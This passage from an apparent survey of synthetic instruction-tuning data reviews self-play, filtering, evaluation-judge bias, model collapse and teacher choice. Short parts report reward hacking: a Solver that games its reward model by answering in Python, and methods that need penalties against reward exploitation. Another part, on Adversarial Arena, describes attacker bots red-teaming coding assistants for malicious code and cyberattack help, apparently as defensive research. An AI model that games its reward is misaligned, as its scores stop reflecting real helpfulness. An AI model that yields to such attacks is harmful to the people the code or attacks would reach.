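When the generated set was four times the size of the real set, SGALM's data scored 5.5 points higher than Self-Instruct's, far more than the margins of error. This comparison favors SGALM because Self-Instruct kept everything it generated, including wrong answers. Majority voting is a fairer comparison because, like SGALM, it uses eight attempts per example. SGALM beat the better voting method by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

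Wu and colleagues describe SGALM's results as a "positive scaling law", but the last doubling of the data added only 0.17 points. They also describe Self-Instruct's decline as "model collapse", a term that usually refers to repeated training on generated data, although the student trained on such data only once. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the trained generator from that of the filter. SGALM is also acting here as a teacher with twice as many parameters as its student, though it is an open-weight model.

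### Language Self-Play

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use one model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, as both a Challenger that writes requests and a Solver that answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers. The Solver is trained to raise the scores, and the Challenger to lower them by writing harder requests. The game uses no real examples, so it has no discriminator to recognise them.

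Suppose the Solver's two answers to one request score 4 and 2, and its two answers to another score 2 and 0. Training makes the Solver more likely to give the better answer to each request. The answers average 3 for the first request and 1 for the second, so the Challenger learns to write more requests like the second. A penalty for moving too far from the original model keeps the Challenger from lowering the Solver's scores with meaningless text.

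With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that was clearly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original Llama also grade each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and usefulness, and added the grade to both players' rewards. The Challenger is now rewarded for hard requests that still lead to a good exchange. This made long training runs possible, but Llama's grades can still miss errors, as the persuasive mistakes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* suggest.

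The Challenger's requests became harder. After 500 iterations, one request was about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects. After 1,000, one was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver's answer included a warning that this might be impossible, but still gave a design. It also gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, instead of about 11 times.

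GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. The original model wins about a third of the time against itself, and the other comparisons are ties or losses. Language Self-Play had a win rate of 40.6 per cent, compared with 40.1 without the added grade and 40.9 for reinforcement learning on Alpaca's dataset, so the model's own requests were about as useful as those written by text-davinci-003. Applying self-play after training on Alpaca's requests raised the win rate from 40.9 to 43.1 per cent. Results got worse on Koala, a set of requests typical of chatbot users, and Kuba and colleagues suspect that the Challenger's requests are too orderly.

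Starting without examples may limit variety more generally. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective number of distinct kinds of request among 1,000 that a model wrote. The best result without seed examples was 12.0, compared with 29.1 for the best of four ways of using Self-Instruct's 175 seeds.

"Data-free" here means without training requests or reference responses. The Solver still learned from an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that its scoring limits what the Solver can achieve. When they used a different reward model, rewards rose but AlpacaEval scores did not.

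Later methods have the model write its own grading criteria. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for open-ended tasks without outside data, but needs quality checks and a length penalty to prevent two ways of exploiting the reward. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) bases the requests, answers and criteria on existing documents, partly to keep the requests from becoming repetitive.

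### Adversarial Arena

In SGALM and Language Self-Play, a model competes with itself, so both sides share its blind spots. Goyal, Sahai and colleagues (2026) instead collected data from a contest between independent teams for *Adversarial Arena*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Amazon invited ten universities to a competition in secure, AI-assisted software development (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). Five teams built bots that tried to obtain malicious code, insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The other five built coding assistants that tried to remain helpful without providing any of these.

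Every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender, each up to five exchanges long, for a total of 5,000 conversations per tournament. Four tournaments produced 19,683 complete conversations. The defenders started from an 8B coding model that Amazon had built for the contest. The rules barred both sides from calling closed models while the bots were running, but the teams could still have used them during development.

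In the contest, an automatic code analyser first looked for vulnerabilities, and the attacker won if it found any. Otherwise, three people with cybersecurity experience voted on whether the defender had complied with a malicious request, and all three agreed in 73 per cent of cases. No discriminator compared responses with reference text.

The ranking rules discounted an attacker's success rate if its successful attacks resembled one another. They multiplied a defender's success rate by the fourth power of its usefulness, measured on ordinary tasks relative to the original model. A defender that blocked 90 per cent of attacks but kept only 90 per cent of its usefulness would score 59, while one that blocked 80 per cent and stayed fully useful would score 80.

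Having several teams added variety. The average distance in meaning was 0.32 between conversations from different attackers and 0.29 between those from the same attacker. In the later tournaments, attackers concentrated on obtaining insecure code because they found it easier than obtaining malicious help.

Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on the conversations in which the defender behaved safely. Training on 9,942 conversations free of insecure code raised the model's rate of secure code from 72.6 to 86.0 per cent. Training on 13,336 conversations free of malicious help raised the rate at which it refused to help with cyberattacks from 57.1 to 73.9 per cent. The paper's headline improvements of 18.47 and 29.42 per cent are relative to the starting scores.

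Unlike SGALM's tests, these measure behaviour. But Goyal and colleagues did not compare the data with an equal number of conversations from a single team or an ordinary generator, so the results don't show how much the competition itself helped. The researchers also penalised defenders for becoming less useful, but their results for Mistral don't show whether it began to refuse harmless questions too.

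## How the quality of generated data is judged

Most measures of data quality, like the score from SGALM's discriminator, capture one property of an example, and none directly shows what a student model will learn from it. Developers therefore have to evaluate the examples and the model trained on them separately. The results can differ. Self-Instruct's examples greatly improved GPT-3, although nearly half of those checked had faults.

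### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument for quality over quantity. They trained LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompt-response pairs: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 from an existing task collection and 200 they wrote themselves. They wanted varied requests but a uniform style of answer, so they filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were short, very long or written in the first person.

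Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent with text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a 65B version of Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as many examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" to explain this. It holds that a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when answering users. Gudibande and colleagues also held that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining.

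"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested how the quality of training data affects LLaMA 7B, using ChatGPT to grade the model's answers from 1 to 6. The model scored half a point higher when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples than on 2,000 unfiltered ones. It also scored higher when trained on Stack Exchange than on wikiHow. The paper attributes this to Stack Exchange's more varied questions, though the two sites differ in other ways too.

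LIMA shows that a small dataset can teach a strong base model to behave like an assistant, but not that more data stops helping. Humpback kept improving well beyond 1,000 examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on LIMA's data with one tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model got many mathematics answers wrong, but GPT-4o still preferred its responses to those of the mathematics-tuned model.

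### Grading the examples

The most direct check is for people to read a sample, and its precision depends on the sample's size. With 200 examples, as in the Self-Instruct audit, a result of 54 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, and a fault that affects one example in a hundred would appear about twice. Mistakes also become harder to spot as teacher models improve, because the text containing them is more fluent.

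In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Three people compared the 13B model trained on this subset with one trained on the full dataset. The model trained on the subset won 63 of 160 comparisons, lost 33 and tied the rest.

On four tests with known answers, the 7B model averaged 27.7 per cent after training on the selected examples, 26.6 after training on 9,229 random ones and 27.9 after training on the full set. Selection therefore beat random sampling by about a point and roughly matched the full dataset with less than a fifth of the data. It also made the dataset depend on a second proprietary model, in addition to text-davinci-003, which had written it.

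Deita, from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), selects examples for complexity, quality and diversity. According to *T-SHIRT* (2025), it rates complexity and quality with separate scoring models trained on ChatGPT labels. A developer can therefore run Deita without contacting OpenAI, but the scores still reflect ChatGPT's judgments. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reports that Deita's quality scorer gave the single-turn examples in its tests the same score, 3, so the scores could not be used to rank them.

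Reward-model scores, which Magpie used as a filter, are another option. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared such scores with signals that take less compute. In each round they selected 1,000 examples, had GPT-4o write a new problem and answer from each, and retrained a small student model on all the data generated so far. They tried this on four reasoning datasets, each with a different student.

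Choosing examples by the student model's loss on its own answer, which indicates how unsure it was, worked at least as well as using a model judge, and often better. Scoring the student's answer with a reward model worked better than scoring the reference answer. The reference answer's score doesn't depend on the student, so it can't show whether the student still has anything to learn from the example.

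### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, built a measure around the student. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without the instruction:

$$\text{IFD}(Q,A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token, $Q$ the instruction and $A$ the answer. If the loss is 2.0 on the answer alone and 1.2 with the instruction, the score is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. A low score means the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict, so the model can already connect the two and has little to learn from the pair. A high score means the instruction helps little, which the researchers interpret as difficulty. A score above 1 means the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, and the researchers discard such pairs as mismatched.

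The formula has no term for correctness. A vague answer that would suit many instructions also gets a high score, because seeing the instruction does little to make the answer easier to predict. The cutoff at 1 removes only the most extreme mismatches.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines the score with perplexities, the exponentials of the losses. The example then scores $e^{1.2}/e^{2.0}$, or 0.45. The two formulas can rank examples differently. A pair with losses of 1.0 and 0.4 scores 0.40 by the first formula and 0.55 by the second, so it ranks as easier than the earlier example by the first formula but harder by the second.

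To apply the score, the team briefly trained LLaMA 7B on 1,000 varied Alpaca examples and used it to score the whole dataset. They then trained a model on the 5 per cent of examples with the highest scores below the cutoff. Human raters preferred this model in 49 of 100 comparisons and the model trained on the full dataset in 26. The model trained on the selected data also scored higher on AlpacaEval (34.7 per cent against 26.5), but lower on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge (36.5 against 41.7). Even GPT-2, a small open model, can compute the scores, so no proprietary model is necessary.

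### Measuring variety

A set of excellent examples can still be too repetitive. To measure this, researchers convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar examples lie close together. Some measures use the distance from each example to its nearest neighbour. Others divide the embeddings into clusters and check how evenly the dataset covers them, for example with the entropy

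$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples in cluster $k$. With four clusters, an even spread gives 1.39, while a dataset with 70 per cent of its examples in one cluster and 10 per cent in each of the others gives 0.94.

*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 diversity measures with model performance. The researchers built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, trained Llama 3 8B on each dataset, and scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Measures of vocabulary hardly distinguished good datasets from bad ones. Distance measures overrated datasets of scattered, unusual examples, and coverage measures underrated them.

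NovelSum adds up each example's distances from the others, giving the most weight to near neighbours. Distances also count for more in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where two similar-looking problems can teach different things. Its developers found a correlation of 0.97 between NovelSum and model performance. That figure may be too high, because some of the datasets consisted largely of duplicates, and a few very poor datasets can raise a correlation. GPT-4 also judged both tests of model performance.

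### Filters against random selection

A filter should beat a random sample of the same size from the same pool. A comparison with only the full dataset can't show whether the choice of examples mattered. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared filters with random selection on a pool of 5.8 million examples and on a 200,000-example sample of that pool. The table gives Llama 2 7B's average score on seven tests. Balanced random selection draws equally from each source in the pool.

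| Selection method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Selecting data by difficulty score gave a lower average than random selection in all three settings. With 326,000 examples, a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have concluded that the filter worked very well, because it scored 57.4 against 43.2 for random selection. Its average was lower because of tests such as SQuAD, which measures reading comprehension, where it scored 17.0 and random selection scored 87.9. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the difficulty score favours particular types of data, and that AlpacaEval rewards training on text from GPT models.

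RDS+, the only method in the table that beat random selection, selects examples for relevance rather than general quality by comparing the model's internal representation of each candidate with those of sample questions from the target tests. Its advantage over random selection depends on the choice of target. When the team used Arena-Hard requests as the target instead, the average with 326,000 examples was still 50.4, but with Llama 3.1 8B and a newer pool, the same substitution gave 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection.

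Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (*Rethinking Data Selection*, November 2026) tested five other difficulty scores on three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. They blame the difficulty scores' poor coverage, since hard examples tend to come from a few regions of the dataset. They grouped the examples into clusters and measured how far each selection's distribution over the clusters diverged from the full dataset's. Accuracy was lower when the divergence was greater, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

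They then divided the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted and picked one example at random from each. This did about as well as random selection on the three narrow datasets. On 50,000 examples from the more varied Tülu 3 mixture, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 combinations of test and sample size, and tied in one. Some of these leads may be noise, since random selection's score on a programming test fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the sample doubled. The risk of selecting by difficulty was clearer. When only 500 examples were selected, the model scored 7.5 and 11.5 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard with two of the difficulty scores, compared with 47.4 with random selection.

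Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, found a better result for instruction-following difficulty. They selected 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, trained two tuned models, and averaged scores on six tests over five runs. The difficulty score beat random selection in five of the six pairings of dataset and model, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. SelectIT, another published filter, did worse than random selection in all six. The difficulty score probably had less opportunity to drop whole subjects than in the study by Ivison and colleagues, because each pool was a single dataset and theirs mixed many.

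Their own filter has the model answer each instruction five times and favors instructions whose answers differ in several ways. It beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points, but the gain depended heavily on its settings. On one dataset, it scored 50.9 with 1,000 clusters but only 45.2 to 46.2 with 200, 500 or 2,000 clusters, while random selection scored 46.1.

### Testing the trained model

Whichever way developers choose the examples, they have to test the model that learns from them. Four tests recur in this field.

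| Test | Requests | Measure | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | Win rate against GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult ones | Win rate against an early GPT-4 | Originally GPT-4 Turbo |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | Score out of ten | GPT-4 |
| IFEval | About 500 with checkable conditions | Share of conditions met | A program |

IFEval needs no model judge, but an essay that is wrong throughout can still pass if it meets the prompt's conditions. The other tests cover open-ended answers, and their value depends on whether the judge's preferences match people's. Arena-Hard's ranking of models correlates at 0.967 with the ranking from human votes on difficult requests. A test that matches human rankings closely across many models can still misrank two similar ones, and comparing datasets usually means comparing similar models.

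*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction for answer length that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the prediction with the length difference set to zero. Suppose two models' answers are equally good, but the extra length of one model's answers adds 0.8 to its log-odds of winning. That model's ordinary win rate is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69 per cent, and its corrected win rate is 50 per cent. The correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website from 0.93 to 0.98.

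Controlling for length does not entirely remove the effect of answer length on win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested one model with instructions to write at different lengths, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent. A six-point gap between models trained on two different datasets may therefore reflect the answer lengths they learned from the data.

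### Position and family resemblance

The order of the answers also affects judges' verdicts. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders. Its verdicts were consistent only 65 per cent of the time, and most of the inconsistent ones favoured the first answer. Researchers now often run each comparison in both orders. In *AlpaGasus*, for instance, a model had to win both times, or win once and tie once, to count as the winner.

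Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's bias toward a familiar style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained copies of two base models on each set of answers, then used each of the three teachers to judge the students against one another.

The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both teachers in a pair. If a student wins 60 per cent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 per cent when the other teacher does, its average is 50 per cent. Its excess is the 10-point difference divided by that average, or 20 per cent. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. The table averages the results on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

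| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could both favour the same style despite the near-zero scores in the last row, because the measure detects only disagreement between judges. Smaller students had higher leakage scores, perhaps because they mainly learn surface features such as format. The bias also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related teacher.

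Using a proprietary judge makes the evaluation depend on a closed model, even if no closed model helped to make the data. If GPT-4o compares a student trained on GPT-4o's output with one trained on the student's own output, the first may win partly because its writing resembles GPT-4o's.

Open judges avoid dependence on a closed service and can agree reasonably well with people. Qwen3-30B-A3B and the self-rewarding Llama 2 70B agreed with human raters 86 and 82 per cent of the time. In *LIMA*, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 78 to 79 per cent of the time, and crowd workers agreed with one another 82 per cent of the time. These figures come from different answers and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the judges. Open judges also have their own preferences, as Llama 3.3 did in the comparison with Gemini.

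### Model collapse

A dataset that passes all these checks once can still do harm if a model is trained repeatedly on its own output. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this problem. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training each generation of a model on the previous one's output gradually distorts what it learns and erases the rarest cases.

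If 1 per cent of a model's output is of some rare kind, 100 samples will contain none of it 37 per cent of the time. A successor trained on those samples is unlikely to produce it, and later generations cannot learn it from their predecessors. Larger samples slow this loss, while sampling at a low temperature speeds it up. At a temperature of 0.5, a token's odds of 1 to 99 against its only alternative fall to 1 to 9,801.

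Keeping the original human data can limit collapse, because rare cases then return in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the error stays bounded when generated data is added to real data instead of replacing it. Dohmatob and colleagues argued in 2025 that some collapse can persist unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Feng and colleagues showed that filtering can also prevent collapse when a verifier selects the data. A verifier adds information that the generator lacked, while a filter that keeps mainly typical examples would remove the rare ones sooner.

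Luo and colleagues illustrate the cost of lost variety with a simple linear model, whose extra error is proportional to

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

where the two matrices describe how widely the real data and the training data vary. Suppose that real data varies equally in two independent directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Training on real data gives 1/1 + 1/1 = 2. If generated data keeps only a tenth of the variance in the second direction, the result is 1/1 + 1/0.1 = 11, so the error is 5.5 times as large. An equal mixture of real and generated data has a variance of 0.55 in that direction, which brings the total down to about 2.8.

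### Five rounds of instruction tuning

Their main experiment, published in July 2026, tested repeated instruction tuning on five tuned open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote new problems, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked and corrected the answers, and the team added 500 examples to a training set that always included the original human data. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the whole set. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science.

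| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct data | With KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Adding 2,500 Self-Instruct examples to the human data gave all five models a lower average score than human data alone, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. The models still ended above their starting points, so they did not collapse in the usual sense. Since gpt-5-mini had checked the answers, the problem lay at least partly in which questions the models wrote.

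Luo and colleagues found that training on generated data tended to strengthen the skills a model was already good at, while its weak skills improved little or got worse. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B improved at problems about money and data but declined at algebra and scheduling. These skill estimates are rough because a language model decided which skills each problem required.

KITE, the researchers' own method, directs the model towards its weak skills and makes unlikely words more common in the questions it writes. Each word's probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p \times \text{rank}^{0.75}$, where the most likely word has rank 1. With three candidate words, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The model then answers each question ten times, and KITE selects from the questions whose answers disagree moderately. Very little disagreement suggests that the model has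 nothing to learn from the question, and a great deal suggests that the question is too hard for it.

The resulting data beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Differences on single tests were often within the variation between runs, but KITE had the highest average on every model. Most of its gain depended on targeting weak skills. Without that step, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. When the researchers extended the experiment to nine rounds with Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy kept rising, but by less each round.

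In a separate test, Llama 3 8B was trained repeatedly on its own continuations of Wikipedia text. With ordinary sampling, its perplexity on real text rose in every generation from the first to the fifth, meaning it got steadily worse at predicting that text. Perplexity stayed stable with KITE's sampling and selection.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-5-mini's corrections make the main experiment partly a form of distillation. Every method that generated data used gpt-5-mini as its checker, so the corrections do not explain why KITE beat Self-Instruct. They may explain part of KITE's lead over human data alone, and the experiment does not show whether the models would have kept improving if they had checked their own answers.

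## What direct comparisons of own and teacher data show

Each method in the earlier sections takes something from another model or from people. The table lists the source used at each of the five points where an outside model can enter.

| Method | Starting model | Instructions | Responses | Selection | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, a closed base model | GPT-3, from 175 human seeds | GPT-3 | Simple filters | Reference answers, team members |
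| Alpaca | LLaMA, base | text-davinci-003, from the same seeds | text-davinci-003 | Simple filters | Team members |
| Dromedary | LLaMA, base | LLaMA, from 195 human seeds | LLaMA, prompted with 16 human principles | Simple filters | Known answers, trained judges, GPT-4 |
| Humpback | LLaMA, base | LLaMA, plus 3,200 human seeds | Web authors, plus the seeds | LLaMA | GPT-4, crowd workers |
| Magpie | Llama 3, base | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct, a separate reward model | GPT-4 Turbo, known answers |
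| SAO | Gemma 2, tuned | Gemma 2, from persona descriptions | Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 | GPT-4 Turbo, open judges, known answers |
| SPIN | Mistral, tuned on UltraChat | UltraChat | OpenAI's models (preferred), the student (rejected) | None | Known answers, GPT-4 |
| Lion | LLaMA, base | text-davinci-003, then ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4, known answers |
| GAD | Qwen2.5 and Llama, tuned | Chatbot users | GPT-5-Chat (reference), the student | A discriminator copied from the student | GPT-4o, human annotators |
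| SGALM | Qwen2.5, tuned | The same Qwen2.5, from human examples | The same Qwen2.5 | The same Qwen2.5 | Known answers |

OpenAI's models generated the responses that Alpaca and Lion imitate and the reference responses in SPIN and GAD. Of the other six methods, only Dromedary and Humpback started from an open base model and made their main training data without using a model someone else had tuned. Magpie, SAO and SGALM used no closed model to make their data, but each relied on an assistant already tuned by a company. Closed models are harder to avoid as judges, and they helped evaluate seven of the ten methods. SGALM is the only method with no closed model in its row, although its tuned starting model may have been trained on a closed model's output.

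The published scores can't be used to rank these ten methods, because the student models, amounts of data and tests all differ. Experiments that train the same student model on data from different sources give better evidence.

### Twenty teachers

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, varied only the model that wrote the responses. They had 19 tuned open-weight models answer the same 100,000 requests from Magpie, which they had also built. They then trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers, and Llama 3.1 8B on 11 of the sets. GPT-4, the twentieth teacher, answered a different mixture of 100,000 requests.

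The table gives results for three students. Each figure is the average of the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, in per cent.

| Teacher (tuned version) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.9 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 10.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 11.5 | 9.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
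| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 | 5.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 8.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.7 | 10.4 | 30.3 |

Xu and colleagues call the pattern the "Larger Models' Paradox", because a larger teacher from the same family often did no better than a medium-sized one. "Paradox" is a little strong for the Llama teachers. Four of the five small students scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher with the 70B teacher than with the 405B teacher, and the fifth scored 0.7 points lower. When the team trained one student on four different samples of the requests, its score varied by 0.9 points, so the 70B teacher's leads may be noise. Still, the 405B teacher brought no clear gain despite having nearly six times the parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, by contrast, the 72B model was a better teacher than the 7B model for every student.

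Students often did relatively well with teachers from their own family. Gemma 2 2B improved most with its own tuned version as teacher, although anyone who has that version already has a finished assistant and little reason to train another. Llama 3.1 8B, however, scored 14.2 with its own tuned version, less than half its score with Qwen2.5 72B.

GPT-4 was the weakest of the seven teachers compared on the mixed requests. A 4B student scored 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 16.2 when trained on Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge disliked GPT-4's shorter answers, so the result is weak evidence that open-weight models write better training data.

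### Adjusting a teacher's reward for compatibility

Training a student on every candidate teacher's answers is expensive. To predict the best teacher in advance, Xu and colleagues propose a compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's responses, and $L$ is the base model's average loss on them before training. The constant $\beta$, set to 3, determines how much the loss counts. Suppose a strong teacher's responses have a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0, while a weaker teacher's have 10 and 0.7. The strong teacher scores 12/4 = 3.0 and the weaker one 10/3.1 = 3.2, so the weaker teacher ranks higher. If the loss on the strong teacher's responses were 0.8, its score would be 12/3.4 = 3.5 and it would rank higher instead.

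On average, the CAR ranking of teachers had a correlation of 0.889 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.871 for the reward alone. With a smaller reward model, CAR did slightly worse than the reward alone, at 0.798 against 0.804. The choice of reward model therefore mattered more than the adjustment, and these results are weak evidence that compatibility explains the paradox.

### Correct answers that students learn badly

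A strong teacher may also give wrong answers, which would complicate any comparison. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only mathematics questions that all nine teachers had answered correctly. The more accurate teachers still did not consistently produce more accurate Qwen2.5 students.

Two other studies found the same with programming agents and with long documents. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), each teacher supplied about 8,100 successful runs on the same set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at solving the tasks, but its runs produced the weakest students. Neither the length of the runs nor explicit recovery from errors explained this result. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained copies of one student model, each on a different teacher's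 answers to identical prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of the group. The best student scored 22.8. Kimi K3's student had picked up its long reasoning but not its accuracy.

The likely reason is that a student has to change more to learn a response to which it assigns a low probability. If the student gives the next token a probability of $p$, SFT pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets about ten times the push of a token with a probability of 0.9. A response full of unlikely tokens therefore tends to change the parameters more. Part of that change may teach the student something new, but the rest goes into copying another writer's phrasing. This can disturb skills the student already had, because they depend on the same parameters.

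Hu and colleagues estimate this learning cost by running the student once over a question $q$ and a candidate answer $a$:

$$S(q,a) = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

The student's average loss per token is $d_A$ on the answer and $d_Q$ on the question. The vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are averages of its internal representations of the two texts, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the penalty's two terms. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $d_Q = 1$, $\lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 = 0.5$ and $\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q = 0.4$, the penalty is 0.12 for an answer with a loss of 0.4 and 0.32 for one with a loss of 0.8, so doubling the loss almost triples the penalty.

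For each mathematics question, the team collected correct answers from 30 open and closed models, then drew one at random from the fifth with the lowest cost. It recalculated the costs after each round of training. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 60.3 per cent on six tests, compared with 56.8 per cent with the best of seven other selection methods. The 3B version averaged 52.4 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent.

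Some of the other selection methods made the student much worse at mathematics, although every mathematics answer they could choose was correct. The 3B student scored 82.8 per cent on GSM8K after training on low-cost answers, but 18.3 per cent after training on answers chosen by instruction-following difficulty. SGALM's developers had measured 68 per cent for the same model before any training. The form or length of the answers probably caused the drop, since correct solutions are unlikely to have taught the model false arithmetic.

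For open-ended requests, all the candidate answers came from a single teacher, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The 7B student trained on low-cost answers still scored 68.6 per cent on IFEval, against 62.7 per cent for the next best method. So the choice among one teacher's answers can matter, as well as the choice of teacher.

### Keeping the student's wording

If unfamiliar phrasing is the problem, a student should learn more when the teacher supplies the ideas and the student supplies the words around them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* with a method called TESSY. The student was Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason before answering, and the teacher was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

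The two models take turns within a single response. The student, Qwen3-8B, might open with "Okay, let's see", then the teacher sets out a step of the algorithm and the student writes the next transition. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time. A small classifier then finds where the text changes between reasoning and style, and the program discards everything after that point and switches to the other model. The student writes the final answer. The teacher wrote about 78 per cent of the tokens.

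The team made several versions of a dataset with 80,000 programming questions, 37,000 of them distinct, and trained Qwen3-8B on each. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Writer of the training responses | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
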